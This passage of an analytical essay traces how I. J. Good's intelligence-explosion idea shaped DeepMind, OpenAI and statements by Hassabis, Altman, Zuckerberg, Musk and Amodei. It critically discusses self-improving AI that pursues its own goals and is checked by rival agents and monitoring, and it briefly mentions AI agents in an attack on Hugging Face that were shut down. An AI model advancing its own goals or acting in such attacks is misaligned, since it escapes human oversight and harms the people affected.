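Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be as simple as a game or as complicated as a stock market. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.

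Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. But the formula places people and all other agents on a single scale, which makes superintelligence a matter of degree. Legg's scale has a highest possible score, which would be achieved by AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described that no real computer could run. An intelligence explosion could get closer to that limit but never pass it. The formula does not show how fast machines would approach the limit, or whether they could improve themselves at all.

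Legg also worried about the danger. At the end of the thesis, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and he argued for careful preparation. In 2011, about a year after he began running an AI company, he gave an interview for Less Wrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. In it he called AI his number one risk for the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered disease.

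### How Thiel's money reached DeepMind

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and needed an investor willing to pay for research with no near-term product. Both Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that summer. Hassabis's talk was titled "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", according to the page for a podcast interview, DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*.

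The journalist Cade Metz describes what followed in *Genius Makers* (2021). The two men got themselves invited to a party at Thiel's house, where Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy, knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the game instead of his company. He suggested that chess had lasted so well because the knight and the bishop are worth about the same but move very differently. Thiel was interested enough to invite them back to make their pitch. According to DeepMind's own page for the interview, too, Hassabis's love of chess helped him get funding.

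Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became an early backer. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby gives much of the credit to another partner, Luke Nosek, according to Shortform (2026), which summarises books and podcasts. Nosek championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make such unpopular bets.

The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different motives. Thiel had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for four years, so he knew the argument for an intelligence explosion well. But a venture capitalist who deliberately looks for unlikely companies can invest without believing that argument, as long as he thinks others have undervalued it.

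Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, had a clearer motive, because Yudkowsky's writings had persuaded him that AI was dangerous. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He has corrected accounts that name him, along with Thiel, as one of its original funders.

DeepMind's money therefore came partly through a network that formed around Vinge's and Yudkowsky's versions of Good's idea, though Hassabis traces his own interest in AI to playing chess as a child, which made him wonder how the brain works. The network mainly helped by bringing him into contact with people who would take the plan seriously.

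### Philosophers, a film-maker and a TED talk

The Summits also helped bring the argument into academic philosophy. Chalmers had known the idea since he was a student, but he wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York spurred him to think further about it. His resulting 2010 paper gave other philosophers a version of Good's argument that they could challenge premise by premise. He remarked that until then people had discussed the subject mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops.

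Barrat came to the idea while working on a documentary in 2000, when he interviewed Clarke. Clarke told him that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and that something more intelligent would steer it instead. Until then, Barrat had been enthusiastic about AI. In his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), whose title adapts Good's phrase, he argued to general readers that AI was cause for alarm.

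In paraphrasing the argument, Barrat promised more than Good had. He wrote that people would not have to invent anything else after the intelligence explosion because machines would meet all their needs. In 1965, Good had written only that machines might be able to solve social problems, including those created by the machines themselves, by people and by microbes.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and became a bestseller. In a TED talk the next year, he called machine intelligence "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make", keeping the word "need" from Good's sentence but leaving out the condition. Most of the second half of the talk is about how to make such a machine safe, but he treats safety as a separate problem for people to solve beforehand. Someone who remembers only the famous line therefore has no reason to think the claim is conditional.

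### The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was an early investor in DeepMind. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Barrat's publisher advertises that Musk also named *Our Final Invention* one of five books everyone should read about the future.

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI with several researchers and engineers that December. Its two best-known founders had therefore both read Bostrom's book, and would have seen Good's paragraph quoted there.

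They were also worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) says the purchase scared Musk so much that he decided to start a rival with Altman. A May 2015 email from Altman to Musk, which became public when Musk later sued OpenAI, supports this account. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

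When Fortune's interviewer asked Hassabis about this history, he spoke of "butterfly effects" and partly credited AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion. He said he knew that OpenAI's founders had watched the match and wanted "a piece of that action". The match may have encouraged them, but it took place in March 2016, three months after they announced the company, so it cannot explain why they founded it.

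Altman also credited Yudkowsky, writing on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, because Yudkowsky had spent years warning against what these companies were doing. But Metz's account of Thiel's party supports the claim about DeepMind, and Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI.

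Altman's reasoning in the email closely resembles Vinge's from 1993. Both men thought rivals would build the machine whatever anyone else did. Vinge concluded that people could at best influence how it began, while Altman concluded that he and Musk should build it. Neither the email nor the blog post shows that Altman got the argument from Vinge, and businesspeople often reason this way about competitors.

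### What changed on the way

People who retold Good's argument kept the explosion and made the danger far more prominent. They dropped most of the rest of his paper, including the neural network. Good had written on his first page that designers would need to understand the human brain or human thought better, and he spent most of the paper trying to do so. Vinge took only the paragraph about the explosion and the sentence from the conclusions.

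Leaving out Good's theory of cell assemblies probably helped the idea to spread. The argument that a machine could design a better one does not depend on how anyone builds the first, so Vinge's readers didn't need an opinion on the theory. The theory, which proposed linking artificial neurons by radio, would also have looked dated by 1993. But without it, readers could easily suppose that Good had made a purely logical argument, when he had been trying to work out how to build the machine.

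DeepMind and OpenAI later built their systems from neural networks, as Good had expected, but there is no sign that they took the approach from him. By the time the companies were growing, neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images and speech, which was reason enough to use them.

Good's doubt that anyone would pay enough for the machine also disappeared. Vinge thought competition made the spending almost automatic. The founders found that money still mattered a great deal. Hassabis told Fortune that he had turned down a higher offer from Meta and sold DeepMind to Google mainly because Google had the computing power to bring AGI closer.

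Graphcore, a British company that makes AI chips, quotes Good's "last invention" paragraph on its website, including the condition that the machine be docile. The post also credits him with seeing that intelligent machines would need complex neural networks. In 2022 the company announced plans for a computer with more connections than the human brain, which it named the Good computer. The expected price was about $120 million, close to the $100 million Good suggested in 1958 for a machine that could design a better one, though his figure would be far higher in 2022 dollars.

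Vinge's vocabulary has lasted better than Good's among the founders. At an event reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

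## Demis Hassabis and the plan to solve intelligence first

Demis Hassabis describes DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. The plan resembles Good's claim because both men expect one kind of machine to make every other problem easier, but Hassabis expects scientists to keep working and to use the machine as a tool. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which solved a famous problem in biology in 2020, when nobody had an AGI. That success makes it more believable that AI could solve other problems, but less clear why intelligence has to be solved first.

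### A plan for investors

Hassabis told the story of the slogan in a 2026 conversation with Stanford University's president at the university (McDowell, 2026). He recalled that in 2010 he took a plan to solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else, to the few venture capitalists then working in Britain. He said the investors "were quite confused", but that he and his colleagues meant it.

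The 2010 date depends on Hassabis's memory, because the early printed versions of the slogan come from after Google bought the company in January 2014. IBTimes UK quoted it in an undated article about a talk at a Google event, where Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said it had over 100 research scientists. *How Deep Learning Can Give Birth to General Artificial Intelligence*, an undated text from the Falling Walls science conference, gives the same slogan but puts the number of experts at more than 150, so it is probably a little later. Clemency Burton-Hill's profile of Hassabis in *The Observer* is firmly dated 16 February 2016. Hassabis may well have used the same words in 2010, but the plan could also be older than the slogan.

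Journalists sometimes shortened the plan. In *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, Whipple (2018) wrote in *The Times* that Hassabis's mission was to use AI "to solve everything in our lives", which seems broader than anything Hassabis had in mind. By about 2020, DeepMind itself described its mission in more restrained terms, as solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. The combined company does not use the slogan in its current description of itself. It writes of building AI "safely and responsibly" and of technologies that "could" advance science and transform work. It refers to "some of the hardest scientific and engineering challenges of our time" in place of the slogan's "everything else".

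At Stanford, Hassabis said in passing that the company might go back to the exact old wording. By November, the website still had the cautious version. But he now thinks AGI is only a few years away, so publicly promising the first step probably sounds less absurd to him than it did to investors in 2010.

### What he meant by it

Hassabis used "solving intelligence" mainly to mean building AGI. Ideally the work would also explain what intelligence is, and AGI might then help people understand consciousness, creativity and dreams. He studied neuroscience partly to look in the brain for ideas for algorithms. In his doctoral research he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, had lost the ability to imagine rich scenes as well as to recall the past.

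Hassabis originally used "everything else" in a narrow sense, to mean medicine and the big questions in science, "all of them". Physics was his favourite subject at school, and he wanted to know what time and reality are. But he decided there were too many such questions for one lifetime, so he would build a tool to help the best experts in every field work faster. He now includes productivity and other uses outside science, though he still works mainly on science and medicine.

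This is an argument for working on intelligence before other problems. It can be right even if AGI never solves everything, because a tool that helps with many problems may be worth building first.

### How he chooses a problem

DeepMind began with video games. Its first big result was a program called DQN, which learned the 1970s game Pong from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, with no separate information about where the ball was. For months it lost every game 21–0, while the company spent its first couple of million dollars. Hassabis wondered whether he had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games. It went on to learn 49 Atari games.

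Games suited this kind of learning because they have a score, so the program always knew how well it was doing. Hassabis looks for something similar in science. As he explained to Manyika, he wants a problem to have three features:

1. The answer lies somewhere in an enormous space of combinations, too large for a computer to try them all.
2. There is enough data to learn what the space is like, or a simulator that can generate more data. Ideally there are both.
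3. There is a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a physical system.

Go has all three features. Hassabis and Manyika put the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰. A program that knows the rules can generate as many games as it needs by playing against itself, and the objective is to win.

Many problems with these features would not be worth years of work, so Hassabis also prefers what he calls root node problems. He pictures all knowledge as a tree, with these problems sitting where large branches begin, so that solving one opens whole new areas of research. Besides protein folding, his examples of suitable fields include fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

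Hassabis expects many natural problems to be learnable. Cells, mountains and the orbits of planets have lasted a long time, and he thinks that whatever survives must have some stable pattern that a neural network could find. A network does a huge amount of computing during training and stores the results in a compact form, so it can answer later questions quickly. But he suspects that some problems are too hard for any ordinary computer to solve in a practical amount of time.

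The argument is plausible, but a pattern can exist in nature without anyone having enough data to learn it. For example, the cause of a rare disease may not be as easy to measure as the orbit of a planet.

### AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each one is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment could take years. For about fifty years they had been trying to predict the shape from the order. Hassabis first heard about the problem as a student at Cambridge, from a friend who talked about it obsessively in the pub.

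An average protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, by the estimate Hassabis uses. A computer that checked a billion billion (10¹⁸) shapes a second would need 10²⁸² seconds to try them all, which is about 10²⁶⁴ times the age of the universe. Yet real proteins fold in milliseconds, so they do not try every shape, and there had to be some regularity that a program could learn.

Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over several decades, which was only just enough data to train AlphaFold. Most people in the field thought AI would need another 10 or 20 years. DeepMind started work on AlphaFold in 2016, immediately after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and released the successful version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020.

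AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network uses such clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, turns the estimates into a three-dimensional structure and refines it over several rounds. During training, the network compared its predictions with known structures and adjusted the strength of its connections to reduce the error.

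Hassabis describes AlphaFold's approach as much the same as AlphaGo's, in which a learned model guides a search through a huge space. He also says the objective is to minimise the protein's free energy. Both descriptions are a little loose. AlphaGo examined many lines of play before each move, whereas AlphaFold 2 mostly improves a single answer. AlphaFold 2 was also trained mainly to match structures that biologists had already found. It therefore needed a large collection of correct answers to learn from, which matters when applying the approach to other problems.

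DeepMind then spent a year using AlphaFold to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science, more than 1,300 for every structure that biologists had found by experiment. It put the predictions in a free public database, with estimates of how reliable each part of a structure was. Hassabis says that more than three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold, some of them for work on neglected tropical diseases and on crops that can withstand climate change.

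AlphaFold therefore has a good claim to have solved a root node problem, though not completely. AlphaFold 2 predicts a static picture of a protein, but proteins move and interact. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules fit together. Hassabis hopes to model a whole chain of interactions next, then a simple cell such as yeast, so that biologists could run most experiments on a computer and use the laboratory only to check the results. He has wanted such a virtual cell for more than twenty years.

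### From proteins to medicines

Alphabet, Google's parent company, launched Isomorphic Labs in November 2021 to turn this work into medicines, with Hassabis as chief executive. He has suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade. He told Semafor, slightly more modestly, that Isomorphic aims to develop technology that can cure "hundreds of diseases".

Nobody has yet taken an Isomorphic drug, even in a trial. In January 2026 Hassabis told Fortune that the company had about 17 drug programmes and was doing early preclinical work on some cancer drugs, which he hoped would start moving towards human trials by the end of the year. Later that year, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reported that several drug candidates were going through the safety studies regulators require before a first human trial. At that point the company expected to begin testing in people by the end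 of 2026.

On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5 billion. It reported positive preclinical results and said the money would help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials", but gave no date for them. Later that month, Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* confirmed that the company had still not tested a medicine in humans.

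Investors and drug companies are interested. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total from three funding rounds at $7.7 billion. Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson are partners, and on 23 November Robinson's *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026) reported a new agreement on cancer drugs with MSD. But these deals are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Lilly paid $45 million upfront, less than 3 per cent of its deal's possible total, and Isomorphic has to earn the rest, up to $1.7 billion, through results.

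The technical evidence also comes mainly from Isomorphic Labs. In February 2026 the company said its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drug molecules fit onto proteins. According to The Pharma Letter, nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

A more accurate program would help chemists design drugs, but design may not be the hardest part. Daphne Koller, who runs another AI drug company, compares a drug to a key and the protein it acts on to a lock. Most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks well, but they are the wrong locks. For many diseases, biologists do not know which protein to target. Koller's company competes for the same investors, so she has an interest in drawing attention to this problem, but her point fits the history of the field. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery,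 counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. Better design tools could simply produce more drugs for those same targets.

Choosing a target also lacks two features that Hassabis looks for. Biologists do not have 150,000 diseases with known causes for a program to learn from, and the real test of success can take years. Hassabis says that knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of drug discovery. He expects the work to need several more breakthroughs as large as AlphaFold, and Isomorphic says it is using the new money partly to understand disease better.

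Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, has made a more modest forecast. He thinks that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about 8, and he hopes it could raise the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from 8 to 12 per cent. Each is a 1.5-fold improvement, so together they would give a company running the same number of projects at once roughly 2.25 times as many new drugs a year. That would be an enormous gain for patients, but far short of solving all disease.

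Solving all disease within a decade would also require much faster human trials. Hassabis has said that computer searches could make drug discovery a thousand times more efficient. But by his own figures about nine in ten drugs fail, and he accepts that Isomorphic will have to test its drugs in people, a bottleneck that faster design does not remove.

### Whether AlphaFold supports the slogan

With AlphaFold, DeepMind solved one of biology's great problems without solving intelligence first. AlphaFold is often the first example people give of AI solving everything else, though Hassabis told his Stanford audience that it is a specialised system. It uses ideas from general AI research but can't write a letter or play Go.

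Hassabis does not see this as a difficulty, because he never wanted the world to wait. He said he would have preferred researchers to build AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they could have used parts of the work to build more specialised systems like AlphaFold. In his view, chatbots ended that possibility. Language models learned far more from text alone than he had expected, which made them valuable products and started a race.

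His ideal plan therefore has the two steps running side by side. Whether AGI is worth building for the sake of the second step depends on how many problems there are and how well specialised systems can handle them. Suppose an AGI takes 20 years to build and then solves each problem in a year, while a specialised system takes four years for each problem, about as long as AlphaFold did. One team with seven problems would need 27 years with AGI and 28 with specialised systems. With fewer problems, specialised systems would be faster. With a hundred, AGI would take 120 years instead of 400, but specialised systems would still produce the first solution 17 years sooner, after four years instead of 21.

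The example assumes that a specialised system can eventually solve every problem, and the best argument for AGI is that this assumption may be wrong. Many of the questions that drew Hassabis to science do not have the three features he looks for in a problem. Physicists have little data on how gravity behaves at the smallest scales. Hassabis himself says that consciousness is not yet a well-posed problem, so nobody could give a program a clear objective for it. To help answer such questions, AI may need to work out what to ask, which AlphaFold cannot do.

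AlphaFold is little help in judging whether an AGI could solve everything. It shows that a learning system can find an answer when people have chosen a good question, collected the data and decided what would count as success. The slogan about solving everything most needs evidence that an AGI could do those three things itself.

AlphaFold does support the weaker claim that research on intelligence in general can help in a field unrelated to games. Methods that DeepMind developed for games proved useful in biology, although people had to adapt them, which took about four years. An AGI that could do that work itself might build hundreds of AlphaFolds. Nobody has shown this yet, but it is a more precise version of the slogan.

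Hassabis is not satisfied with the evidence so far either. He said at Stanford that there should be "20 AlphaFolds" and that people in the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it. The shortage could mean that few important problems meet his conditions, or that the race to build chatbots has taken researchers and chips away from science. Bonk (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, mentions a report that Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team. The chemist John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026.

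### How close he thinks the first step is

In 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, an interview from the week after Google's developer conference, he said 2029 was possible. He thought AI agents had shown that the industry was on the right technical path.

He also listed several things the systems still lacked. The most important for science is the creativity to produce a new hypothesis, because he considers asking the right question the hardest part of research. At Davos he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, "has not been cracked yet". He wanted better memory too.

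His dates do not fit together very well. He told Manyika that for the next decade or so AI would be a tool and human experts would supply the hypotheses. But by his own definition, an AGI has every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to come up with general relativity. If one arrives in 2030, it should be able to form its own hypotheses several years before that decade is over. He may mean that people will go on deciding what to study even when machines could do it, or he may have become more optimistic between the two interviews.

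Hassabis does not think that machines have begun to improve themselves in Good's sense. He told Axios that the companies are seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet get better on their own. He said that all the leading laboratories are working on stronger forms of self-improvement, which he expects to speed up research but also to bring risks.

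This is a sober description from someone who had just announced that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He had argued with colleagues about whether to end the conference with that line. He admitted to Axios that he chose a provocative phrase partly because he thought economists and governments were not taking AGI seriously enough, so the date he gives is a better guide to his forecast than the phrase.

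Hassabis also uses "singularity" in a mild sense, to mean the new era around the arrival of AGI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and Vinge meant the point beyond which people can no longer predict the future. A person can believe we are in the foothills of Hassabis's new era without believing that an intelligence explosion has begun.

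Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to unfold ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century, which he multiplies to get a hundredfold change. The Industrial Revolution's impact has no standard unit, so the number only conveys how seriously he takes AGI. In his January interview with Fortune, he said that a "new golden era of discovery" would come in 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). That would be 6 to 11 years after his date for AGI, so he seems to expect a considerable delay between solving intelligence and benefiting from it.

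### His change of job

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to messages to staff from him and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with Hassabis for over 13 years, took charge of the laboratory and reports to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reported the same change for Fortune in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

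Hassabis stayed at the company and still advises its leaders on research. He also remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, which referred to him by that title in its November announcement.

In his message he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what happened next. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic, because he thought curing diseases such as cancer would be the best way to prove AI's value. He has handed the slogan's first step, solving intelligence, to Kavukcuoglu and is spending more of his own time on the second, using it to solve other problems.

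Hassabis may also have changed roles for more mundane reasons. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and several leading researchers had gone to competitors. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent that day. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing such a role for a long time, which could be true even if the delays affected the timing.

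### Hassabis and Good

Good and Hassabis both describe a machine that would transform every field of knowledge, but for different reasons. Good's argument depended on machines designing better machines, so the first ultraintelligent machine mattered mainly because of its successors. Hassabis relies on a general tool that scientists can apply to one problem after another. If self-improvement stays "soft", Good's explosion never happens, but Hassabis's plan can still work, only more slowly.

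Hassabis's argument is weak in a different place from Good's, because he has to show that his tool works in each field. Good didn't have to, since he defined his machine as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, which would make it useful in any science. Hassabis's best examples so far come from fields with plenty of data and a clear measure of success.

Good and Hassabis also disagree about what would be left for people to do. Hassabis expects AI to make scientists perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient for the next decade, and thinks that after that the systems might become more like collaborators. In both cases, people would still be inventing. He also says that if AGI leads to a world without scarcity, it will need a kind of economic system that nobody has tried. He wants economists of the stature of Keynes, whom Good used as a unit for measuring the machine's worth,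 to start designing that system now.

The slogan hints at Good's docility condition only in the word "use", since people can use AGI to solve everything else only if it does what they want. Hassabis worries about this, but he looks for safeguards more in human institutions than in advice from the machine. He describes the competition between laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that takes longer to make its system safe gives an advantage to one that does not. He wants regulation that can adapt very quickly as the technology changes. He also recommends building the first AGI purely as a tool and deciding later whether to make machines that seem conscious.

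Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Hassabis makes a similar but weaker claim. He says he would be much more worried about disease, energy and the climate if he did not think AI was coming, but he does not say that people would die out without it. He would also have preferred to build it more slowly.

Little evidence suggests that Hassabis took his plan from Good. At Stanford he named Turing, the physicist Richard Feynman, science fiction and Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as early influences. In his conversation with Manyika he mentioned ten thinkers, from Aristotle to von Neumann. He did not name Good in either conversation or in his message to staff. He may have cited Good elsewhere, and he almost certainly knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion, since he founded DeepMind with Legg and spoke at a Singularity Summit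 in the same year. But an ambitious student who loved physics and was good at programming could have arrived at "solve intelligence first" without that idea.

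## How other AI leaders use the idea and how critics explain it

Hassabis's plan can work without an intelligence explosion. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei all say that rapid self-improvement or the singularity has begun, or at least that they see the first signs. They have mostly kept Good's idea of a self-improvement loop without his conclusion, and none of them tells people that they will have nothing left to invent. Some critics attribute the idea's appeal to the money it brings in, and others to an inherited ideology or a religious hope.

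### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He meant that existing AI tools already help researchers build better ones. This is Good's loop with people still involved. Altman conceded that it is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

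Altman adds two feedback loops. In the first, income from AI pays for more data centres, which run better AI, which earns more. In the second, people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots and chips. This would partly answer the bottleneck objection, since physical work could then speed up as well as thought, but nobody has robots that can do all this.

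He suggests that AI might eventually do a decade of research in a year, or even a month. A decade in a month is 120 times the normal speed. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the parts of research that AI cannot speed up now take less than 1 per cent of the total time.

Altman doesn't accept the last-invention thesis. He expects people to "figure out new things to do and new things to want", and he thinks good ideas will be scarce once building things is cheap. That fits poorly with his forecast that AI would probably produce novel insights in 2026, because AI would then be supplying ideas too. He also argues that people care about each other and not much about machines. This might protect a singer's job, but it is less likely to protect an inventor's, since few patients care who invented their medicine.

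Altman still sets a condition, which is that people first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He wants them to make superintelligence cheap and widely available only after that. This is Bostrom's order rather than Good's, because people find the solution before they have the machine. But Altman also says that the takeoff has already started, so by his account the process began before anyone met the condition.

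It is unclear what he means by "singularity". He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If ability doubles every year, graphs of any two ten-year periods have exactly the same shape, so no year stands out. In the equation for continuous improvement, this is the case where *r* is 1, but a mathematical singularity requires *r* to be above 1.

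In July 2026 Altman nevertheless told a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out a problem with the gentle version of the singularity: if daily life still looks normal, people can take each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Altman's favourite image, the event horizon, has the same problem, because an astronaut who crossed this boundary of a very large black hole would notice nothing special.

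### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg's first version of the idea, in Meta's short July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, was vaguer. He wrote that the company had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He gave no figures or examples, so he may have meant only that engineers were using AI to write code. He wrote two sentences about the risks and did not suggest that people would stop inventing.

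The loop is far more important in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published in August 2026. He argues that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that does not devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With only 1 per cent of the world's computing power, such a system would outweigh everyone else combined, by 100 units to 99.

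Zuckerberg wants companies to build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement and still use the "significant majority" of it for people's own goals. His example shows why a majority might not be enough. Suppose the companies give a fifth of their computing power to self-improving systems, and those systems become 100 times as efficient. That fifth would then outweigh the other four fifths by 25 to 1, unless the companies quickly passed the improvements on to the systems that people use.

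Good wanted the machine to be docile, but Zuckerberg doesn't require this. He writes that an AI that recursively improves itself is by definition advancing its own goals, and that this isn't harmful in itself as long as people hold more power overall. He says companies should watch such a system closely and act together if it behaves badly. His main safeguard is a large number of superintelligent agents, each working for a different person or business, that keep one another in check. He compares this to a court in which both sides have a superintelligent lawyer. The comparison assumes a judge whom neither lawyer can fool. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, notes that he also skips the most likely case, in which everyone has access but some people have much more than others.

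He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, because nobody would adopt an agent they couldn't trust. Social media feeds are a counterexample. Altman cites them in his post as misaligned AI because they serve people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones, yet billions of people use them, many on Meta's own services.

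Zuckerberg almost reverses Good on invention. He writes that "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence" and expects everyone to have "invention superpowers". In his account, the machine does much of the inventing, but people decide what they want it to invent. He also expects plenty of jobs, because computing power will always be limited and companies will do better to use it for valuable new things than to replace workers. This is a version of the comparative advantage argument. Meta's own business doesn't fit that argument very well so far. PPC Land reports that the company's automated advertising system, which does work that human media buyers used to do, was bringing in more than $75 billion a year by mid-2026.

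### Musk's announcements

Musk has used the word "singularity" most freely. LaPresse (2026) reported that he said on a January podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", a point of no return. At the end of that month he described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, as the "very early stages" of the singularity. He announced the singularity again in July, in reply to a post that included the attack on Hugging Face among recent advances.

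Neither Moltbook nor the attack is evidence for Good's loop, because no machine designed a better machine in either case. Ma (2026) adds in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of Moltbook's most sensational posts, or told bots to write them. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

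In his post about Moltbook, Musk also said that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That is correct by a wide margin, but it measures how much energy remains unused, not whether AI systems are improving themselves.

In these statements, Musk attributes AI's exponential growth to better algorithms, chips and data, but does not say that machines produce the improvements. He promises abundance and calls Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, the most important product ever. He does not discuss whether people will still need to invent, and he does not add the condition that AI must stay under control, though he has warned about its dangers for years.

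Musk's record as a forecaster is poor. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects both Musk's claim and Altman's in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines have advanced much further on some than on others, so he doubts that any single moment will ever deserve to be called the Singularity.

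### Amodei's exponential

Amodei avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", as Axios has noted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he uses the phrase mainly for the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. This trend could continue even if no machine ever helped to design another. But in the best-known scaling law, from a 2020 paper that Amodei co-wrote, doubling the computing power reduces a model's prediction error by only about 3 per cent. Steady progress therefore requires computing power to keep multiplying and somebody to keep paying for it, so the exponential is partly a trend in spending.

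Amodei treats Good's loop as an additional reason to expect fast progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that AI's work on Anthropic's code was already speeding up development of the next generation of systems. "This loop has already started", he wrote, and AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Anthropic was more careful in June, reserving "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design its own successor without people and saying "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible if Amodei's loop includes the engineers. His co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* in May (Clark, 2026) that an AI able to develop its own successor might come soon and would "utterly transform the economy". He also called it hubris or insanity to think that building AI carries no risk.

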